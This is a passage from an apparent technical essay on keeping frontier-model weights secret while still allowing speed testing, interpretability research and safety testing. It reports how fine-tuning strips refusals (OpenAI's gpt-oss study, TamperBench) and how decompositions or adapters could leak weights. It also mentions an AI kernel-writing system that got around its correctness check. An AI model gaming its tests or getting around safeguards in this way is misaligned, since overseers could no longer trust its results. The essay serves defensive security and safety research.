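1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95 tokens

where the 1 is the token that the large model always adds itself. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, measured this for Llama 3.3 70B with EAGLE-3, a small drafting network attached to the large model. With three drafted tokens, a pass yielded 3.00 tokens for programming but only 1.71 for questions in various languages. The average was 2.44, and text generation became 1.9 times as fast with 32 requests at once. With bigger batches the arithmetic units have less time to spare, and drafting a single token can be better than drafting three.

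More recent drafters do better. Zeng and Zanette (2026) report in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* that EAGLE-4 raised the speed of Qwen3.8-27B from 127 to 405 tokens a second for a single user, at 4.3 tokens per pass. Their own method reached 452 tokens a second. It draws the random numbers before drafting, so the drafter can favour the tokens those numbers make likely. To set it up for a new pair of models, an engineer calibrates two values on one to three prompts.

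Agreement between a draft model and a target model is meaningless when both have random weights. Even with real weights, random prompts give misleading results. Abramovich and colleagues found that they overstated throughput by 23 percent on average. Sometimes the target model treats the prompt as noise and gives a stock reply, which the draft model can easily predict.

But a speed test can use one published number in place of the real agreement between the draft and large models. AMD's *Forced acceptance length* documents a setting that accepts drafted tokens at a fixed rate without comparing them with the large model's choice. For Moonshot's Kimi K3 with seven drafted tokens, the published figure is 3.78 tokens per pass, so the program always accepts the first two drafts and accepts the third 78 percent of the time. The output text is worthless, but the timing is realistic. vLLM and SGLang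 have the same setting. For a secret model, somebody has to measure the number once on the real weights, and a mediated tool could return it for each subject in a few dozen bytes. A smaller model from the same family may also give a fair estimate. On one of Zeng and Zanette's test sets, EAGLE-3 achieved 2.83 tokens per pass with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2.82 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

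### Rounding errors and power

A kernel that calculates with 8-bit numbers can be fast but too inaccurate, and its accuracy depends on the values it multiplies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a flaw in the chips DeepSeek used. When they multiply 8-bit numbers, they add up 32 products at a time but keep only 14 bits of each, counted from the leading bit of the largest product. If the largest product is 1,000, any product smaller than 1/16 is lost. DeepSeek's kernel reduces the error by moving the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

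The loss of accuracy from this depends on how often very large and very small products are added together, so tests on evenly spread random numbers overstate a kernel's accuracy. Engineers can add outliers to the random numbers, using a list of each tensor's largest values and a histogram of the rest. That still wouldn't reproduce every fault, since a histogram doesn't record the coincidence that caused the rounding error in GPT-2's training. A public model of similar design is a better test because its patterns come from real training. The last check has to run on the secret weights, using a parity test that returns one error figure per layer.

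The values of a model's weights have a small effect on its speed. In 2024 Horace He, a developer of the PyTorch software, showed that an Nvidia chip multiplied matrices containing zeros or other predictable values faster than matrices containing random ones. A chip's circuits use power when bits switch between 0 and 1, which happens less often with predictable values, and a chip slows down when it reaches its power limit. An engineer who tested a model filled with zeros would therefore overestimate its speed. Using random numbers with the same spread as the real weights avoids most of this error, and requires only one number per tensor from the real model.

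### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now write kernels too, and they don't need the weights either. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has language models rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that do best in an automatic test. Google used it on a matrix-multiplication kernel for training its Gemini models. It tested the new versions on matrix shapes that the kernel's users had multiplied, and held back half of those shapes for a final check. For an attention kernel, the test compared the new version's results with the old one's on random inputs.

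An AI system can therefore try thousands of kernels outside the protected system, and only the best one has to be brought inside. Reviewers should read that kernel closely, because automatic tests are easy to game. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct its claims about a kernel-writing system that had found a way around the test's correctness check. A kernel running inside the protected system could also leak the weights, which a speed test wouldn't reveal.

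### The case for real weights at full scale

Engineers who want real weights can point out that simulations have been wrong about speed by a factor of two. DeepSeek published detailed timings of its system, for which it simulated an "absolutely balanced" choice of experts. LMSYS compared prefill speeds, leaving out cached input:

| System | Input tokens per second per machine |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service | 32,206 |
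| SGLang, the model's own choice of experts | 50,302 |
| SGLang, simulated even choice | 59,337 |
| DeepSeek's published timings, simulated even choice | 62,713 |

In SGLang's tests, the uneven choice of experts slowed inference by about 15 percent. The live service was much slower still, presumably because real requests vary in length and don't always fill the machines. Some faults also appear only under such conditions, as Anthropic's compiler bug did with certain batch sizes.

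This argument supports testing on the live system, but it gives little reason to let engineers read the weights there. From a test at full scale, they need timings, counts and error messages. They can also do much of the work earlier and more cheaply. They can start with NVIDIA's *Mocker*, which imitates a serving program's scheduling and memory management without any AI chips. Next, they can run dummy weights on a few machines, with measured expert counts and a fixed acceptance rate, and then a public model with real text. LMSYS's tools can use expert counts from two machines to simulate a cluster of 22. Results from Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues support this approach, since the share of tokens that went to the busiest expert hardly changed when they spread a model over more chips.

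A more serious objection is that review could slow engineers down. SemiAnalysis reports that engineers made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release. They could not have worked at that pace if they had waited a day for a signature on every new kernel. If they tested with dummy weights, most versions would not need a signature. But a company launching a secret model would still have to review the final kernels quickly, or pay more to run the model on slower ones until the review was done.

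Engineers would also find it less convenient to diagnose a slow live system. They normally record when each kernel starts and stops on each chip. If a decoding step runs 30 kernels in each of 61 layers, and each entry takes 100 bytes, the record of one step on one chip is about 180 KB, which RAND's connection could send in half an hour. The records for all 144 chips total 26 MB and would take nearly three days. A program inside the protected system can pick out the slowest chips first and send only their records. But a dump of a chip's memory after a crash contains that chip's share of the weights, so engineers would have to examine it inside the protected system.

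## Interpreting the parameters themselves through parameter decomposition

Dummy weights are useless to interpretability researchers, who study what a model has learned and how it computes its answers. They hope their findings will make models easier to predict and control, so a company that cares about safety has reason to give these researchers good access.

Most of this research studies activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for a particular text. A researcher records one layer's activations over a lot of text and trains a small second network to rewrite each list as a mix of a few recurring patterns, which ideally correspond to concepts. This requires a tool that returns the activations of a chosen layer, but not the values of the weights. At 20 KB per token, the activations for a billion tokens would take up 20 TB, so the second network has to train inside the protected system.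 Some experiments also change the activations partway through a run to see how the answer changes, and the same tool could offer this as another fixed operation.

Other researchers study the weights, because the weights carry out the computation and the activations are only its results. A second network trained on activations can produce the right values through a different computation from the model's. It also tends to split one general pattern into many narrow ones if it is large enough. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the weights into parts instead, an approach called parameter decomposition.

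### Splitting a table into parts that a program can remove

Braun and colleagues wanted to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed in as small a number as possible for any one input. In their method, every component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components would have taken a thousand times the memory. The researcher also had to guess beforehand how many components an input needs.

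Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles. They write each weight table W as a sum of the simplest possible tables:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Here u_c and v_c are lists of numbers, and the entry in row i and column j of component c is the i-th number of u_c times the j-th number of v_c. Each component responds to one input pattern, v_c, and writes one output pattern, u_c. Describing one component of a 10,000 by 10,000 table takes 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. There can be more components than the table has rows or columns.

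Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). It is the sum of two components:

- A, with u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1), which has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1)
- B, with u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), which has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), the whole table W gives (4, 2), and so does A alone, because B's contributions cancel to zero. For (1, −1) only B matters, and for (1, 0) both parts matter. These two parts are hard to guess from the four numbers in W.

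To find such parts automatically, a small extra network predicts for each input x how important each component is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The program then weakens the components by random amounts. It multiplies component c by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays whole, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between intact and gone. In the example with the input (1, 1), the right prediction is 1 for A and 0 for B. If r is 0.3 for B, the table becomes A + 0.3B, with rows (2.3, 1.7) and (0.7, 1.3), and the output is still (4, 2). If the extra network had wrongly predicted 0 for A and r were 0.5, the output would have been (2, 1).

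Training adjusts the components and the extra network together to reduce a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference between the outputs of the original and the weakened model
- Σ_c |g_c|ᵖ, which penalises calling components important (p is a positive constant)
- the average squared difference between W and the sum of the components

Without the penalty, the program could call everything important and never make a mistake. (The full method also tests the first quantity with one layer weakened at a time, because weakening all of them at once makes training noisy.)

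Randomly weakening the unimportant parts is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If they were all removed, a program could pass by creating a separate component for every text in its training data and marking it as important for that text only. The output would be perfect even though the explanation was worthless. With random weakening, the components created for other texts often stay partly switched on and spoil the output.

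### From toy networks to a small language model

The first two papers tested their methods on tiny networks whose workings were known. One network had to store 40 features in ten numbers. The method of Braun and colleagues found 40 components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6 percent too short. The stochastic method found them at nearly the right length. Another network, with about 100,000 weights, computed 100 simple functions using only 50 neurons (the intermediate values in a layer). In the table of weights leading into the neurons, both methods found one component for each function.

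In the table leading out, Braun and colleagues had again found about a hundred separate parts, but the stochastic method found a single block that the network used as a whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey concluded that the earlier result was wrong because of a poorly chosen setting for the number of active components.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a third version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which the researchers had trained themselves. They decomposed 24 tables containing 28 million weights in total, and left out the large tables at the model's input and output. The program still weakens components at random, but it now also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, and trains the components to withstand it. A further penalty discourages components that the model needs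 very often, because a single component can otherwise combine two unrelated jobs.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 components but used only about 10,000, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. Varying the room from half to four times that size hardly changed the number of components used, whereas the number of patterns found by activation-based methods grew roughly in line with the room available.

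| What the program keeps | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The components identified as important therefore account for much of what the model does, but not all of it. The decomposition also fails under a determined search for harmful removals. Although the search could fully remove only supposedly unimportant components, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, since some combinations of removals may exploit random noise rather than a real mistake in the decomposition.

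Even so, the components show things that are hard to see in other ways. Researchers have usually studied attention one head at a time, but here one query component and one key component together made tokens attend to recent text across several heads. Removing that query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. In another case, the model had to close the angle bracket in "< u , v". Removing two components lowered the probability it gave the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.046.

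They also edited the model by hand. They picked a component active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its output pattern with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional add-on trained on 947 examples produced the same behavior with less damage to other text, and the researchers admit that they chose an easy case. But specifying such an edit requires just a component number, a token and a strength, so a mediated tool could make it for someone who never sees the weights.

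### Why exporting the decomposition exports the model

Because the components of a decomposition have to add up to the original weights, anyone who has all of them can rebuild the weights, though a researcher might regard the decomposition as a research result, like a table of measurements. Bushnaq and colleagues also store the remainder, Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, which makes the sum exact. A thief would hardly need the remainder, since the loss without it is 2.72.

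The decomposition also contains more than twice as many numbers as the weights it came from. Each component has at least 1,536 numbers, the count for the smallest tables, so the 38,912 components have at least 60 million in total. A company should treat the decomposition as a full copy of the weights, although a thief would still need the input and output tables to run the model.

The training that produces the decomposition must also stay where the weights are kept. The extra network reads 27,648 activations for every token, and its training run covered 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself was trained on. Storing those activations at two bytes each would take 725 TB, while the model fits in 134 MB.

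A researcher's findings from all this are much smaller. The table below shows roughly how large each item would be for a large model with 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrices, and how long it would take to send over RAND's connection.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and component counts | under 1 KB | seconds |
| One component at 16 bits per number | 40 KB | 6 minutes |
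| A graph of 162 components with every possible link | 104 KB | 16 minutes |
| Short labels for 10,000 components | 1 MB | 2.5 hours |
| 10,000 components, enough to rebuild one table | 400 MB | 6 weeks |

A researcher could therefore take out a few dozen components to study elsewhere, provided someone counts how many have been taken from each table. The count has to cover the whole company, because colleagues could each take a different part. Labels need a different check. A language model can write them from texts on which a component is active. If those texts come from private data, the labelling has to happen inside and the texts have to stay there.

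The graph is the most useful of these for explaining an answer. It shows how strongly each component influenced later ones on a particular text. The 162-component graph, for example, traces the prediction of a closing bracket right after "< u". Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. They consider this a shortcoming and want to work towards explanations that describe the whole computation. The same limitation is an advantage for security, but that advantage would shrink as the research succeeded, because a complete explanation of a model would be a working copy of it in another form.

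Parameter decomposition could also make partial exports riskier. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only one subject, which might take much less compute, and mention that this could be used to remove the components for biology. A thief might instead take only the components needed for a dangerous subject. This is speculative, since a model also needs general language skills to be useful, but an output limit based on the size of the whole model would not account for it.

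### Finding memorised text through loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also split up weight tables in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, but they didn't have to train any components. They wanted to separate the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses more generally. Their method uses loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction.

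Memorised text depends on precise weights, so the loss on that text curves sharply in some direction. Each memorised text has its own direction, so these directions look flat when the curvature is averaged over enough text. For example, a direction with a curvature of 50 for one text in a hundred and zero for the rest averages 0.5, while a direction that every text uses, with a curvature of 2 each time, averages 2.

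To find them, a program runs the model on about 20 million tokens. For each table W it collects the incoming activations a and the gradients g on the output side, and computes two averages:

A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ

A shows which input patterns are common, and G shows which output patterns affect the loss. A standard calculation splits A into separate directions v_j with strengths μ_j, and G into directions u_i with strengths λ_i. The table is then a sum of simple parts,

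W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

and the curvature along each part is approximately λᵢμⱼ. The program keeps the parts with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, and kept 60 percent of the curvature. Before the edit, the model could continue nearly every passage in their test set word for word for 48 tokens; afterwards, it could do so for 3.4 percent. For famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. An earlier method that trains on examples of what to forget reduced that rate only to 60 percent. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

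The edit harmed some skills much more than others. The model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that come with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on facts it had to recall by itself, and 66 to 74 percent on maths. In one problem about sheep, it wrote out the same reasoning as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and the experiments don't show which. The researchers expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

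The program reads the weights, activations and gradients, but the person who runs it chooses only some layers and a percentage and gets back a few scores, so it would be straightforward to run as an audited job. A and G are each as large as the 10,000 by 10,000 table they describe, so they would stay inside the audited environment. The edited model would too, because it is another full copy of the weights. A simpler version of the edit needs no text and drops the parts of W that contribute least to W. On the 7-billion-parameter model it worked almost as well, though on a smaller model it left more of the quotations intact.

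### Reading single neurons again

Researchers developed most of these methods because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an explanation using neurons needs no more active parts than one using patterns from a second trained network.

To judge what a neuron does, a researcher has to record its activations over a lot of text. The neuron's contribution to the next layer is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so measuring that contribution directly requires both. Arora and colleagues trace influence with gradients, which require a backward pass through the weights, but a program can run that pass without showing the weights to anyone.

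If this result holds for frontier models, it makes restricted access easier. A service could take a neuron's number and return the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. This would take a few kilobytes, and nobody would have to train a second network first. In a layer 10,000 numbers wide, one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights would add another 40 KB, about as much as one component. Attention may still need a more elaborate method. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that researchers will use a suite of tools, with parameter decomposition for attention.

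### Research that nobody can specify in advance

All of these methods could now run as audited jobs, but safety researchers can object that access restrictions would have prevented their invention. In exploratory work, each result determines what to try next, so a researcher can't tell a reviewer months in advance which program they will need. If every step takes a day to approve, the research slows down while the models keep improving, and the company may end up protecting its weights well without anyone understanding them.

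The history of parameter decomposition supports this objection. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method changed many times in response to experimental results. Applying it to a new model usually means adjusting six settings, three of which need extensive tuning. The disagreement over the toy network's outgoing table is more troubling. If a company had built the first method into an approved tool in early 2025, its researchers would have kept getting a wrong answer, and without freer access they might not have noticed. RAND also noted that most existing software assumes full access to the weights.

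The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists interpretability among the work that needs direct access to the weights, which confines it to signed code in the Weight Enclave. The standard leaves open whether a chip could check that such work follows an approved order of steps. Checking this would be harder than for checkpoint conversion, because an interpretability experiment might read a table, remove part of it, run the model and then read another table depending on the result.

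The standard also keeps research experiments run by AI models out of the enclaves. Bushnaq and colleagues want to automate the analysis of components because tracing them by hand took a lot of work, even for a few short texts. To study a protected model, an AI system that chose and wrote its own experiments would have to submit each program to the same review as a human researcher.

One reply is that researchers can explore freely in an isolated room. This answers most of the objection, but it has practical drawbacks. A decomposition needs many chips for a long time, so the room needs its own cluster. Someone has to bring in new software, and researchers who could otherwise work from anywhere have to travel to the room and share a limited number of places.

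Researchers can also send code in and get small results back. This suits work where the code is stable and only the settings change, such as tuning a decomposition or testing which layers to edit for memorisation. Reviewers could approve the library once and allow any settings within a range. Sending code in works poorly for inventing a new method.

The strongest reply is that most of the invention doesn't require a secret model. Braun and colleagues used toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own small model, and Merullo and colleagues worked on open models. A company's restrictions on its frontier model would not have delayed any of this work. Toy networks were better than a real model for the early work, because the researchers knew the right answer and could tell when a method had failed.

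But a trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times as large as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and they expect unforeseen problems as they scale the method up. Researchers will find some of these problems in open models of intermediate size. Others may appear only in the frontier model, and so may the behaviour that safety researchers most want to explain. To let them work on that model, a company would need an isolated room with enough chips. It would have to build the room before the researchers ask for it, because otherwise the quickest solution will be to grant them an exception.

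## Testing safeguards by fine-tuning and OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Safety teams that test a model's safeguards want to change its weights, whereas interpretability researchers mostly want to read them. A chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon because its developer trained it to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Safety teams try this to learn what someone could do with stolen or openly published weights. They usually start by loading the weights, because ordinary fine-tuning software works that way.

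### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each table, called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

The scaling factor α is fixed. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, then B is 10,000 by r and A is r by 10,000. With r = 32, B and A have 320,000 parameters each, so the adapter has 640,000 in total, compared with 100 million in W. Training with Adam takes 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so the adapter needs 9 MB, while training all of W would need 1.4 GB.

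In return, the engineer accepts a limit on what training can change, because BA is always a sum of 32 simple tables like the components in parameter decomposition. This seems to be enough for many purposes. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in many important uses, especially reinforcement learning, according to *Tinker*, an overview of the lab's remote fine-tuning service.

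### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of other open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker can change that behavior. The researchers wanted to know how capable an attacker could make the model in these areas, and whether that would exceed what people could already get elsewhere.

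OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker by using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to train a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. One stage of training brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions. The researchers also trained the model on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking, with access to a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

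The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" risk level of its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
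|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | about equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
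| Professional hacking challenges | worse | not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | both 0% | not compared |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, so the team had to undo the safeguards before measuring its ability. The fine-tuned model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent. It stayed below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

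Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, and neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the fine-tuned model didn't try the browser in 74 percent of cases. It usually failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Three other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four points.

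Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, though the company did not release the fine-tuned versions.

The comparison with other open models was probably unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They may also have underestimated the worst case, because their training data were limited and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still lead to a dangerous model.

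In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since done one for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models.

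### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing refusals exposes what a model already knows, so a developer could try to keep it from learning the dangerous parts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the text and some without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

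O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public test of relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not harm their general abilities.

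The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. They also did not regain the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the leading defences added after training.

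The attack's 10,000 steps took only 17 hours on two chips, which might cost around $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the public test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions about threats when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Another defence blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

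OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. A model can probably learn most facts from the remaining half, so a developer may have to remove nearly all the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also small and far from the state of the art, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing information.

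### A benchmark that every model failed

Developers tend to overestimate their own defences. Casper and colleagues note that papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but other researchers usually defeat the same kinds of defences within several hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, to settle such disagreements. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, and tested 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method.

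A second model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, because crude fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B graded most harmful had fallen from 59 to 18 percent on the knowledge test.

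Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the scores. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so larger models do not seem to be safer. Seven defences the researchers applied themselves mostly failed too. The benchmark measures refusals rather than missing knowledge, so these results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

### Fine-tuning over a connection

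These tests require five operations on the weights: sending in data, computing gradients, updating the weights, sampling answers from the updated model, and saving a version to continue from. None of them requires a copy of the original weights on the tester's machine.

Tinker already offers all five remotely. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab released it in October 2025. Users write a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the service does the work on its own chips. It handles models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters, and Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* includes gpt-oss-120b. The base models' weights are public, so Tinker doesn't need to keep them secret, but a company could build a similar service for a model with secret weights. The table compares Tinker with RAND's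 pair of functions.

| Operation | Tinker | RAND's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Send data | tokens | lists of numbers that stand for tokens |
| Compute gradients | returns a log probability for each chosen token | returns the final layer's results and the gradients of the inputs |
| Update the weights | one call with a few settings | not described |
| Sample | prompt in, text out | a separate function, as for customers |
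| Save | a named version on the provider's servers | not described |

Tinker also lets users write their own loss functions, as Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* documents. If ℓₜ is the log probability of token t, the gradient of any loss L that depends only on these values is

∇L = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) ∇ℓₜ

Only ∇ℓₜ requires the weights, so the user's computer can calculate ∂L/∂ℓₜ, which is one number per token. The user's code therefore never has to run on the machine that holds the weights, and cannot return a weight disguised as a loss, which is the attack RAND warned about.

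This design also sends out far less data. For a model with lists of 10,000 numbers, RAND's functions return 40 KB per token, while one log probability takes 4 bytes. For O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, the totals are 12 TB and 1.2 GB. Even 1.2 GB would take more than four months to send at 400 KB an hour. If the tester uses a standard loss and receives only its average at each step, the whole run returns 40 KB. Tinker can also run some custom losses on its servers, but a service for a secret model would have to give that code access only to the log probabilities.

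What users may download is a separate decision. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes an export function for using a trained model elsewhere. In an earlier version of the documentation, *Downloading Weights*, the download contains the adapter and its settings, and users add the adapter to the public base model themselves.

Exporting the adapter would be unwise, even though it can't run without the secret base model. For a model of 500 billion parameters made up of tables like W, an adapter with r = 32 has 3.2 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.4 GB, which is most of the output that RAND's 1 percent limit allows in a year. The adapter could also reveal part of the model, because somebody could in principle train it to cancel some of W, and BA would then contain that part with its sign reversed. A tester who wants only scores doesn't need the adapter, so the service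 can keep it.

### Attacks that are not on the menu

A service like Tinker is enough for many of the published tests. A tester can use it to remove refusals, to check whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, or to train the model on a dangerous subject. It also suits biology tests with web browsing, which would be hard to run in an isolated room. The protected system can send the model's search requests to an outside program that returns the pages. But if the model writes 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each during a training run, it would produce about 2 GB of text, so most of the text would have to stay inside the protected system.

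Tinker offers only adapter training and a choice of two optimizers. At least three of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* can't be run on it, because two change all the weights and one alters the model's internal values as it runs. The missing options would have made little difference in that benchmark, where harmful full fine-tuning reached an average score of 0.82 and harmful adapters 0.81. The most effective attack, at 0.84, differs mainly in its training examples, which a tester can send to any service like Tinker.

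Other kinds of tampering need operations that Tinker lacks. Casper and colleagues list pruning, editing particular weights, merging two models and quantization, all of which can weaken safeguards. They add that researchers have not yet tried most of these against models trained to resist tampering, so nobody knows how much a test based on fine-tuning alone misses. A security team could add a reviewed function for each known method, but it can't do so in advance for a new optimizer or an attack that nobody has described.

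The main objection to a fixed menu is therefore that it makes the model look safer than it is, because a thief who has the files can do anything with them. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. Under that attack, it reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, every model they tried scored at least 0.82, whichever version of the defence they used. A company whose service capped testers at 64 steps might have concluded that its model was nearly tamper-proof.

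However, testers could run any program they bring and change the weights however they want inside a closed environment that lets only scores leave. Repeating all of *TamperBench* would take about 7,500 runs. A harmfulness score and a knowledge score for each run would total 60 KB, which RAND's output-limited server could send in nine minutes. The limit on total output would still have to apply, because even scores can leak weights.

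This seems the right answer for the most important tests, but they would need an isolated room or an environment like RAND's option B, because the Weight Enclave accepts only signed code. Testers could first develop new attacks on public models, then use their limited time with the secret model to adapt those attacks to it.

Testers sometimes need to read a model's answers as well as its scores. Hossain and colleagues had to read some of the answers to find out why certain Llama models scored higher than others after tampering. They concluded that the higher scores came from better answers rather than fewer refusals. A hundred answers of 4 KB each would fit into an hour's output, but if they contain real instructions for a weapon, the tester should read them inside rather than send them out.

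### The model without safeguards

A successful test leaves the company with a model that will help with any request. This model is more dangerous than the original because a thief wouldn't have to remove the safeguards, and it may also have extra training in biology or hacking. It needs at least as much protection as the original. So does the adapter, because anyone who has already stolen the base model could use it to reproduce the fine-tuned model without repeating the training. The company should guard specialist training data just as carefully if it contains dangerous instructions.

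A search like Hossain and colleagues' could leave thousands of such versions on disk if the program saved every attempt. On Tinker, a saved version stays until the user deletes it, unless the user sets an expiry time of between one hour and ten years. Users can also publish a version so that others can load it. These defaults are reasonable for public models, but a service for a secret model should make every version expire soon after the test and prevent anyone from publishing or exporting it.

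Deletion has to cover the optimizer's state, any merged or quantized copies and the backups. Safety teams will have good reasons to keep some versions, such as comparing them with the next model, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. The company could allow this by keeping one such version per model in the enclave, with a named owner, and requiring the same approvals to keep it longer than planned as to make a new full copy of the weights.

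## How exceptions become standing routes, and Microsoft's stolen signing key

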